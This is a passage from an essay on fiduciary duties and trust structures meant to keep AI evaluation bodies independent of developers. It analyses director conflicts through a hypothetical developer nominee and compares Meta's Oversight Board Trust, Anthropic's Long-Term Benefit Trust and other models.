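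Pell has a conflict under the conflict rule even before she speaks, because her shares will lose value if the launch slips and, as an employee, she also has duties to Halden. The charter probably permits her to hold both positions, since it reserves a seat for Halden's nominee. Similarly, some trustees in *Edge* were members of the pension scheme and benefited from their own decision, and the UK Supreme Court cites that case as one of the rare exceptions to the usual rules. But a seat on the board doesn't entitle Pell to vote for Halden's benefit.

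Under *Cowan*, Pell must serve the standards body. If she votes against the 10% mark because Halden told her to, she breaks that duty. She also breaks the proper purpose rule, because the power to set pass marks exists to protect the public, not Halden's launch date. If she honestly believes that a 10% mark would block harmless models, her purpose may be proper, but she still has a conflict, and neither she nor the other directors can be sure how much it affected her belief. The impartiality rule adds little unless the charter names groups with competing claims, such as small developers and the public. If it does, she could favour one of them only if she had no stake in the choice.

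Whether Pell has to hand over a profit depends on how she made it. Suppose Halden pays her a $100,000 bonus for blocking the stricter mark. That bonus is plainly linked to her directorship, so the money belongs to the standards body. If every engineer at Halden receives the same bonus when the model launches on time, Pell can argue that she earned hers for her work as an engineer. A court would ask whether the bonus resulted to a significant extent from her position on the board. It wouldn't accept the defense that she could have resigned from the board first and still received the bonus.

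### Disclosure, consent and leaving the room

The other directors already know where Pell works, but they need to know more. In *Hopcraft*, the UK Supreme Court held that partial disclosure is no defence and that valid consent requires disclosure of all the material facts. Here, those facts would include her shares, any bonus and the 20% result. Halden may regard the result as confidential, in which case Pell can't satisfy both of her duties, whether she discloses it or not. Her safest course is to tell the board that she has a conflict she can't fully describe, and to take no part in the decision.

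A fiduciary with a conflict needs consent, and disclosure alone isn't enough. Under the profit rule, a fiduciary can't keep a gain just because the person they serve knew about it, unless that person also agreed that they could keep it. A company usually consents through its members or its other directors. British company law lets directors authorise many of a colleague's conflicts but doesn't count the votes of directors with an interest in the matter. In Pell's case, directors nominated by other developers whose models would also fail shouldn't decide whether to excuse her, so the decision would fall to the five directors whom no developer nominated.

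Recusal, or withdrawing from a decision because of a conflict, doesn't fully solve the problem if only Pell withdraws. The vote is then tied at four to four, and under most voting rules the stricter mark fails, as Halden wanted. If all four nominees withdraw, the five directors with no employer affected by the outcome can decide by a majority. A charter should therefore require everyone with a similar conflict to withdraw together, and set the quorum low enough for the others to act. An independent substitute could also take Pell's place for the vote.

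Pell could still help by explaining in writing, before the discussion, how attackers use repeated attempts, and then answering questions while someone takes minutes. But if nearly everything on the board's agenda affects Halden, she will spend most meetings outside the room, and Halden might as well send her as an adviser without a vote.

If Pell votes anyway and someone later proves it, the standards body could seek several remedies.

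| Remedy | Against whom | What the body must show |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over the profit | Pell | The profit came from her position and she had no informed consent to keep it |
| Paying the value of a secret payment | Halden | It paid a fiduciary in its dealings with the body without the body's informed consent |
| Handing over Halden's own gain | Halden | It dishonestly helped Pell to break her duty, and profited from doing so |
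| Compensation | Pell, and Halden if it dishonestly helped | The breach caused the body a loss |
| Setting the decision aside | The board's decision | The conflict or an improper purpose undermined the vote |

Secret payments are the easiest case, because the payer owes the amount without proof of loss or gain. The standards body would find it much harder to recover the money that Halden made by launching on time. It would have to prove dishonesty, which the UK Supreme Court called "no mean forensic task" and a common reason why such claims fail or never start. Compensation might be close to zero, since the body loses very little from a lenient pass mark. The losses fall on later victims of cyberattacks, and Pell didn't owe her duty to them.

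Setting the decision aside is probably the most useful remedy for AI, because it removes the bad pass mark. But if Pell's vote had blocked a change, cancelling the vote would leave the old mark in place until the board voted again, and by then Halden's model could be on sale.

### Should a good decision excuse a conflict?

The strict rules can punish people who did nothing harmful, as happened to Boardman, and legal scholars disagree about whether that is justified. Suppose a trustee sells his own house to the trust for $480,000 when its market value is $500,000, so the trust gains $20,000. Under the traditional American "no further inquiry" rule, the beneficiary can still cancel the sale without showing that the price was unfair. If the house's value then falls to $400,000, the beneficiary can return it and get the $480,000 back.

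John Langbein of Yale criticized this rule in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005). He would require trustees to act in the beneficiary's *best* interest rather than the beneficiary's *sole* interest. A trustee with a conflict could then defend the sale of the house, but would have to prove that it was prudent and good for the trust.

Langbein argued that the strict rule dates from a time when English courts were bad at finding facts. Modern courts can compel witnesses and documents, and modern trustees must keep better records. Company law had already moved from forbidding directors' conflicts to asking whether a deal was fair. Trust law had accumulated many exceptions, including ones for trustees' fees and for banks that deposit trust money with themselves, so he thought the rule no longer described what trustees did. The rule also prevented deals that would have benefited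 both sides.

Melanie Leslie of Cardozo School of Law replied in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (2005) that the trustee controls most of the information, and that a beneficiary who has to argue about fairness faces an expensive lawsuit against the person who wrote the records. The beneficiary of a family trust also usually can't leave, whereas shareholders who distrust a director can sell their shares. She argued that the strict rule stops few good deals, because a trustee with a fair proposal can ask the beneficiaries or a court to approve it first, and that a vaguer standard would mainly help trustees who preferred not to seek approval.

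The losing side in *Rukhadze* argued, much as Langbein does, that modern courts deal with "what if" questions every day and no longer need a rule that avoids them. The UK Supreme Court was unpersuaded, and noted that judges can already soften the rule by awarding fiduciaries payment for their work. The case concerned disloyal fiduciaries keeping profits rather than transactions that help a beneficiary, so it doesn't settle the debate between Langbein and Leslie. But it shows that the court has kept a strict rule despite improvements in fact-finding.

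Langbein's proposal fits house sales better than pass marks. A court can compare the $480,000 with the prices of similar houses, but it has no market price for a pass mark of 10% or 50%. If Pell could defend her vote by proving that it was in the body's best interest, the court would have to decide how dangerous Halden's model was, with much of the evidence coming from Halden. The strict rule avoids this kind of dispute.

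But one of Leslie's arguments is weaker for AI than for family trusts, because it relies on the trustee's ability to get approval in advance. A standards body that serves the public can't ask everyone for consent, and a court would take months to consider a test that needs updating next week. A strict rule without a practical way to get approval could exclude useful people. The best compromise is probably to forbid people with conflicts from voting, without exception, but be more lenient about letting them give advice, with the unconflicted directors deciding what advice to accept.

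### Where loyalty stops helping

Fiduciary law is much less useful for an evaluator hired by a developer. The public may depend on the evaluator's report, and a mistake could hurt thousands of people, but under *Hopcraft* dependence doesn't create a duty of loyalty unless the evaluator has undertaken one. If the contract makes the evaluator Halden's agent, it may even owe loyalty to Halden. A contractual or statutory duty to be accurate doesn't require a fiduciary relationship and would be easier to establish.

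An evaluator could promise in writing to act only in the public interest. That would clarify its position, but a promise to everyone is hard to enforce. The public can't give informed consent to a conflict, and someone whose hospital suffers a cyberattack three years after Pell's vote would struggle to connect the attack to the vote. Some people would also accept more risk than others to get a useful model sooner. A duty of impartiality requires a board to consider both groups fairly, but it doesn't determine what the pass mark should be.

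*Edge* involved a much smaller version of the same difficulty. According to Maitland Chambers, the ombudsman's procedure had no general way to represent the pension scheme's members as a class, so not everyone affected could be heard. Pension scheme members at least appear on a list. When a company director is disloyal, the company normally brings the claim, so Pell's own board would have to decide whether to sue her. The other developers' nominees may not want to set that precedent. A trust with a named enforcer might avoid this problem.

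Loyalty also doesn't make anyone competent. The law treats skill separately, under the duty of care, and a court will usually ask whether a board took reasonable advice, not whether it found the right answer. Nine directors with no ties to any developer could loyally approve a test that allows only one attempt at each network because none of them knew that attackers try repeatedly. Pell would have known, so a body that sends her out of the room needs to employ someone else who knows how attackers work.

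## How could a trust protect an evaluation body?

If Joan Pell votes for Halden's benefit, the other directors decide whether to sue her, and three of them also owe their seats to developers. A trust can give someone outside the board the right to go to court. It can also prevent developers from controlling the evaluators' money. But whoever sets up a trust writes its terms, and two of the best-known trusts in technology leave important powers with the company or its shareholders.

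### The parts of a trust

A settlor creates a trust by transferring property to trustees. The trustees legally own the property but must use it for the trust's beneficiaries or for its stated purpose. In many American states, the settlor can cancel a trust and take the property back unless its terms make it irrevocable. Those terms are therefore needed if the trust has to continue after a dispute with its funders.

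The beneficiaries of a family trust can sue trustees who misuse the money, but a trust set up for a purpose may have no beneficiary who can sue. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), the English judge Sir William Grant refused to uphold a trust for "benevolence and liberality", reasoning that a court must be able to enforce a trust in somebody's favour. The law makes an exception for charitable trusts, whose purposes must benefit the public in recognised ways, such as by advancing education or science. The attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, and in England the Charity Commission also supervises the trustees.

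A trust that tests AI systems for dangers and publishes the results would probably count as charitable. US tax law lists "testing for public safety" among the purposes that can exempt an organisation from income tax. The case for charitable status would be weaker if the trust mainly certified products for companies that paid for the certification.

English law rejects most purpose trusts that aren't charitable, but Delaware allows them by statute. The terms can name an enforcer, a person with the right to take the trustees to court. According to Business Law Today (2019), Delaware also lets settlors, who create the trusts, alter the trustees' fiduciary duties, and sometimes eliminate them, to promote the trust's purpose. A careful settlor can use that flexibility to design strong protections, but a developer could use it to keep control of the evaluation body.

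A charitable trust with a named enforcer is probably the best choice for AI evaluation. An attorney general has many other cases and may have political reasons to leave a large employer alone. The enforcer could be a lawyer or a consumer group, with its own budget and a right to see the trust's records. Neither the trustees nor developers should choose the enforcer.

In many American states, the settlor of a charitable trust can also sue to enforce it. Halden could use this right to argue that the trustees had strayed from their purpose when they gave its model a failing grade. The trustees could ask each developer to give up the right in writing before they accept its money.

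### Building an evaluation trust

The following design is an illustration, although existing bodies use several of its parts. Suppose Halden and three other developers each give $125 million to a trust, for a total of $500 million. The trust owns a non-profit company, which employs the evaluators. The trustees protect the money and appoint the company's directors. Because they don't write tests or set pass marks, they don't need to be experts on cyberattacks, which makes it easier to find trustees with no ties to developers.

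The company might run tests itself or oversee other organisations that do. Kalkar and colleagues describe a body that would decide which firms qualify as IVOs and check that they still qualify. This body could be part of a government agency or a standalone institution, and a trust could own the standalone version.

Now suppose the company adopts ten attempts at each network for its cyberattack test, and Halden's next model is about to fail.

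| Feature of the trust | What Halden might otherwise do | Does it need a new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable gifts in cash | Take its money back | No |
| A stated public purpose | Argue that tests should help the industry compete | No |
| Outside nominators, with removal only by a court | Appoint an ally or remove a critic | No |
| One fixed term for each trustee | Reward or punish trustees at reappointment | No |
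| Recusal | Rely on the vote of a trustee who owns its shares | No |
| A two-year ban on working for developers | Hint at a well-paid job | Perhaps, because some states refuse to enforce such contracts |
| Published votes and reasons | Lobby the trustees in private | No |
| Accounts filed with a court, and an enforcer | Count on nobody noticing or suing | Not if a court agrees to supervise |
| Amendments without a role for funders | Rewrite the rules, or block a useful change | No |
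| Access to unreleased models | Refuse to be tested | Yes, unless developers agree |
| Regular new funding | Let the money run out | Yes, unless developers agree |

The gifts should be in cash because a trust that owned Halden's shares would lose money whenever a failed test lowered Halden's share price. The trust's purpose might be "to find out how AI systems could harm the public, and to publish the results". A trustee who tried to replace the evaluation body's directors because Halden disliked a test would be using the power of appointment for the wrong purpose, even if the trustee gained nothing personally.

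The trust could have seven trustees, nominated by bodies such as a science academy, a judges' association and a consumer group. Each would serve a single seven-year term, and one would leave every year. Even if Halden gained control of every new nomination, it would need four years to get a majority. Since nobody could serve twice, trustees would have no reason to please anyone in the hope of being reappointed.

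The two-year ban on later employment may deter good candidates, so the trust could pay former trustees while it lasts. If one trustee left each year and each received $200,000 a year, the trust would be paying two former trustees at once, or $400,000 a year. Payment may also help where the ban is hard to enforce. California, where many AI companies are based, voids most contracts that restrict someone's future work.

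Amending the trust could require approval from six of the seven trustees and a court. Developers could send comments to the court like anyone else, but they wouldn't have to consent. The court should refuse any amendment that would let a developer appoint trustees.

### How much money would it need?

An endowment that spends about 4% of its value each year has a reasonable chance of lasting indefinitely. At that rate, $500 million yields $20 million a year. To spend $70 million a year, the trust would need $1.75 billion.

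METR's $71 million in commitments gives a rough idea of what a leading evaluator might need, though the commitments may cover several years. If METR spent the money in one year, an endowment would have to hold about $1.8 billion to provide the same amount every year. If the money lasted two years, the endowment would need about $890 million. The $500 million trust could pay for a smaller evaluator or part of METR's work, but not for several organisations of METR's size.

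Leading developers could afford much more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, so $1.75 billion would be about 1.3% of it. Developers' reluctance to give up control may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

The 4% rule also works only if the evaluator's costs rise no faster than the fund. If salaries and computing costs grew by 10% a year while the trust's income grew by 3%, after ten years the income would pay for only about half of the original work. The trustees could instead spend the whole fund over ten years. With a 4% return, $500 million would provide about $62 million a year, three times what the endowment would provide. But near the end of the decade the evaluators would have to ask developers for more money, and developers could then punish them for unwelcome results.

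### Meta's Oversight Board Trust

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to keep or remove posts on Facebook and Instagram, is already in this position. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) announced an initial $130 million for the trust that funds the Board. A 4% payout on that sum would be $5.2 million a year, about a sixth of the $30 million annual minimum that Meta later promised. The trust was therefore always likely to need more money from the company that the Board judges.

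The trust is a Delaware non-charitable purpose trust, and it owns a company that runs the Board. The current trust agreement, published by the Oversight Board (2026), makes the trust irrevocable, so Meta can't simply demand its money back. The trustees also have a duty to protect the Board's independent judgement. But the agreement leaves Meta with many other powers.

Meta fills vacancies among the three to six individual trustees and chooses the chair, whose vote decides most ties. A trustee's first term lasts two years and later terms last three. Meta can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of any term. It can also do so in the first six months of each later term, a period that the marked-up text of December 2025 apparently extends to twelve months. If so, a trustee who displeases Meta could lose the position during 18 of the 36 months of a later term.

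Meta can also consent to a trustee's conflict of interest, and that trustee then has no greater burden to justify a decision than one without a conflict. These trustees serve a purpose, which can't give consent, so the agreement gives that role to Meta, the company with the greatest interest in the Board's decisions.

For tax reasons, a clause lets Meta take any of the trust's assets if it replaces them with property of equal value. The trustees must check the value, but the property could include listed shares, and the clause doesn't rule out Meta's own. A similar clause would be especially awkward in an AI trust because it would let Halden swap the evaluators' cash for Halden stock.

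Meta has no duty to add money to the fund, except for certain insurance costs. The trustees can recommend new funding, but Meta can decline "in its sole and absolute discretion". In practice, Meta has kept paying. The Oversight Board announced a further $150 million contribution, and in May 2026 Meta committed funds through 2028. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the amount wasn't public and that Meta had transferred only part of the money for 2028.

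The Board has acted independently of Meta. In April 2025 it sharply criticised Meta for ending fact-checking in the United States and relaxing rules on subjects such as immigration, and Meta still agreed to fund it the following year. The Board has also made more than 200 binding rulings on individual posts, which can correct how Meta applies its content policies. But it can only recommend changes to the policies themselves, so Meta still sets the criteria.

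Meta also has to consent to any amendment the trustees propose, and this has mattered in practice. Tolomia reports that the Board wants to work with AI companies, which would require changes to its governing documents, and that Meta hasn't moved forward with this. An AI evaluation trust with the same rule couldn't start testing a new kind of system until its original funder agreed.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

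Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power over Anthropic than Meta's trust has over Meta, but Anthropic's shareholders may be able to change it. The trust is meant to keep the company faithful to its public mission, and it doesn't set evaluation criteria. Since April, however, it has had to approve the choice of external reviewers for Anthropic's risk reports, so the trust's independence affects the reviewers' independence.

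*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a Delaware purpose trust with five voting trustees. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements are designed to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October as a step towards selling shares to the public. According to the filing, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of stock. That stock gives the trustees no share of the profits.

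Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, which keeps investors out of the choice and is better than Meta's arrangement. Trustees serve one-year terms, according to Anthropic as quoted in a blog post, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports the latest appointment, in October. But with annual elections among five people, three trustees could quickly drop a colleague who disagreed with them. Non-renewable seven-year terms would protect a dissenter better.

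The power to change the trust is a greater concern. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post written before Anthropic filed to go public, quotes lawyers who said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders. The company and some long-term stockholders could also enforce the trust in court.

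An evaluation trust should do almost the opposite on both points. If the main people with a right to enforce the trust were investors in Halden, they would be more likely to sue over a strict test than a lenient one.

In its October filing, Anthropic set out a new share structure for its public offering. Just before the offering closed, a company owned by the seven co-founders would receive 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Other employees would receive special stock that let them vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Most of them own shares in Anthropic, so they have a financial interest in any dispute between its mission and its profits.

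Outsiders can't easily check how this would work, because the trust agreement wasn't public when loops described it in October. The company's charter at that time required the trust's consent to convert the trust's special stock into ordinary stock. But that protection is weaker if stockholders can use the private agreement to change the trust.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for some kind of override. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, and few investors would want five people to control the board permanently with no way to correct them. An evaluation trust would control much less property, and a court could remove trustees who abused their position, so it has less need for an override by the companies it tests.

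### Mixing public and industry money

The Health Effects Institute in Boston shows that industry can pay for research that may produce unwelcome findings without controlling it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry founded the institute in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle pollution, and each has traditionally provided half of its core funding. The institute is a non-profit corporation rather than a trust.

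The institute's research committee selects and oversees studies. When a study is finished, a review committee that played no part in selecting it examines the work and publishes a commentary with the results. The institute publishes findings whether or not they suit its sponsors.

Its best-known test came after two large American studies in the 1990s linked fine-particle pollution to early deaths. Industry groups wanted the raw data, which the researchers didn't want to release because it included confidential health information. The institute, which the motor industry helped to fund, arranged for an independent team to reanalyse the data. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings, strengthening the case for stricter pollution limits.

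This example is encouraging, but the EPA sets the limits, rather than the institute. A car maker that influenced a study would still have to persuade the agency to accept the study's conclusions. An AI evaluation trust could copy this division by reporting how many networks Halden's model gets into with one, four and ten attempts. A public authority would then decide which figure matters and how high it can be.

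Separate committees would also help in writing the test. One could propose the method, and another could review it, asking, for example, why it allows only one attempt. The reviewers might share the designers' assumptions if both came from the same few laboratories, so the trust should recruit some reviewers from fields such as statistics and insurance.

Unlike the illustrative trust, joint funding lets either sponsor stop paying, and losing half the money would badly damage the institute. Two sponsors with different interests are still safer than one, since neither can close the institute alone and each has reason to object if the other interferes.

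### A deadline for conflicted trustees

American bond law has a useful rule for when a trustee turns out to have a conflict of interest. A company that sells bonds to the public usually appoints and pays a bank to represent the buyers as trustee, much as a developer chooses and pays an evaluator. The bank may also have lent money to the company. If the company runs out of money, the bank might try to recover its own loan before helping the bondholders.

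The Trust Indenture Act of 1939 lists specific relationships that count as conflicts, including some loans and shareholdings. After a default, a trustee that finds it has such a conflict must end the conflict or resign within 90 days, unless the default is resolved first. If the trustee does neither, it must tell the bondholders. Anyone who has held the bonds for at least six months can then ask a court to replace the trustee.

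An evaluation trust could adopt the list, the deadline and the right to go to court. The deadline would have to be much shorter, because 90 days could cover the whole period between Halden's last safety test and its next launch. A trustee or director with a conflict might have seven days to sell the shares or resign, and should have no vote in the meantime. The enforcer would take the place of the bondholders in court.

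The Act tolerates many conflicts until a default because a bond trustee usually has little discretion before then. But evaluators make their most important choices before anything goes wrong. If an evaluation trust waited for a serious cyberattack before dealing with a conflict, the person with the conflict might already have approved limiting the test to one attempt per network, which let the dangerous model pass. The strict rules should therefore apply from the first discussion of a test.

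### Like-minded trustees

Halden might not need to control the trustees if they already share its executives' views. People who know enough about AI to be useful trustees may have worked with developers, attended the same conferences and come to believe that a slower launch does more harm than good. Recusing trustees who have a financial interest doesn't address this influence on their opinions.

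Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's trust, which he thinks looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Experience on boards and in public service may help trustees control executives but not help them recognise a weak safety test. In an evaluation trust, the trustees could be generalists because the evaluators would provide the technical knowledge, but some trustees would still need to be willing to question the evaluators.

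Having different organizations nominate trustees would reduce the problem, since a consumer group and a science academy probably wouldn't choose the same kind of person. Publishing each trustee's reasons would also let outsiders notice if all seven kept accepting the same weak argument. No trust deed can guarantee that trustees will be open-minded, but this objection applies at least as strongly to boards that developers appoint.

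### Can the trust's duties become empty?

Good candidates may refuse to serve as trustees if an honest mistake could bankrupt them. Settlors often respond with an exemption clause, which protects trustees from paying for losses they cause. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), the English Court of Appeal considered a clause that made trustees liable only for losses from their "own actual fraud". A beneficiary argued the clause was too broad to be valid.

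The court upheld it, even though it excused gross negligence. Lord Justice Millett held that a trust must keep an "irreducible core of obligations", without which there would be no trust. That core includes a duty to act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries, but not a duty to take care. He counted reckless indifference to the beneficiaries' interests as dishonesty.

Meta's trust comes close to that minimum. Its trustees are liable only for bad faith or reckless indifference to the trust's purpose, and whoever sues them must provide clear and convincing evidence. They may also disregard the duty of loyalty when making investments. Where the law allows, the agreement excuses them from filing accounts with a court. Each of these terms may have an innocent explanation, but together they leave outsiders with few ways to hold a trustee accountable.

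Exempting trustees from paying compensation would do less harm in AI evaluation than in a family trust, because a court might award almost nothing for a lenient pass mark. The trust deed could exempt trustees from damages for honest mistakes and provide for liability insurance, while preserving the court's power to remove trustees and set aside their decisions. It shouldn't exempt a trustee who hides a conflict or takes a secret payment.

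The deed should also prevent a funder from waiving the trustees' duties. Otherwise, Halden could offer the trustees a favour and then permit them to accept it.

### Purposes that go out of date

An irrevocable trust protects its founders' purpose from later changes, including changes that would improve it. Facebook created the Oversight Board Trust in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. The trust's current purpose is to support independent decisions about "content governance" on online platforms. That purpose is broad enough to cover other social networks, but a body that reviews posts can't simply start judging whether an AI model could help a hacker.

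If the evaluation trust's purpose were "to test chatbots by asking them dangerous questions", the evaluators might have no clear power to test agents that break into networks on their own. A purpose that describes harm to the public instead of a particular technology or test should last longer. The trustees could also review the wording every five years and ask the court to amend it if necessary.

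Charitable trusts have an extra protection because a court can usually redirect the money to a similar charitable purpose if the original one becomes impossible or impractical. Halden might exploit this by arguing that the trust had become useless because developers wouldn't give it access to their models. Since the developers would have caused that problem themselves, the court should hear from the enforcer before accepting the argument.

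### Getting through the developer's door

Even with $500 million and perfect trustees, a trust has no right to see an unreleased model. It can test released models through an ordinary customer account, but by then the public can use them too, and the developer might close the account. Meta's trust agreement has a similar limit, since companies that fund the trust promise only that they "intend to follow" the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts.

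The developers could sign contracts with the trust when they make their gifts. Halden might promise to provide every new model for testing 30 days before release, or else pay the trust $50 million. The enforcer could then sue if the trustees let Halden break its promise. But the contracts would bind only the developers that signed them, and if launching early were worth $200 million to Halden, it would do better to pay the $50 million and launch without a test.

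A legislature could close this gap by forbidding the release of the most capable models until an approved evaluator has tested them, and by giving that evaluator a right of access to the records and staff it needs. It could also require developers to make regular payments, as the pooled funds described earlier would, so that the trust doesn't have to ask them for money when its costs rise. The trust could then hire evaluators with the payments, and Halden couldn't avoid a test by denying them access.
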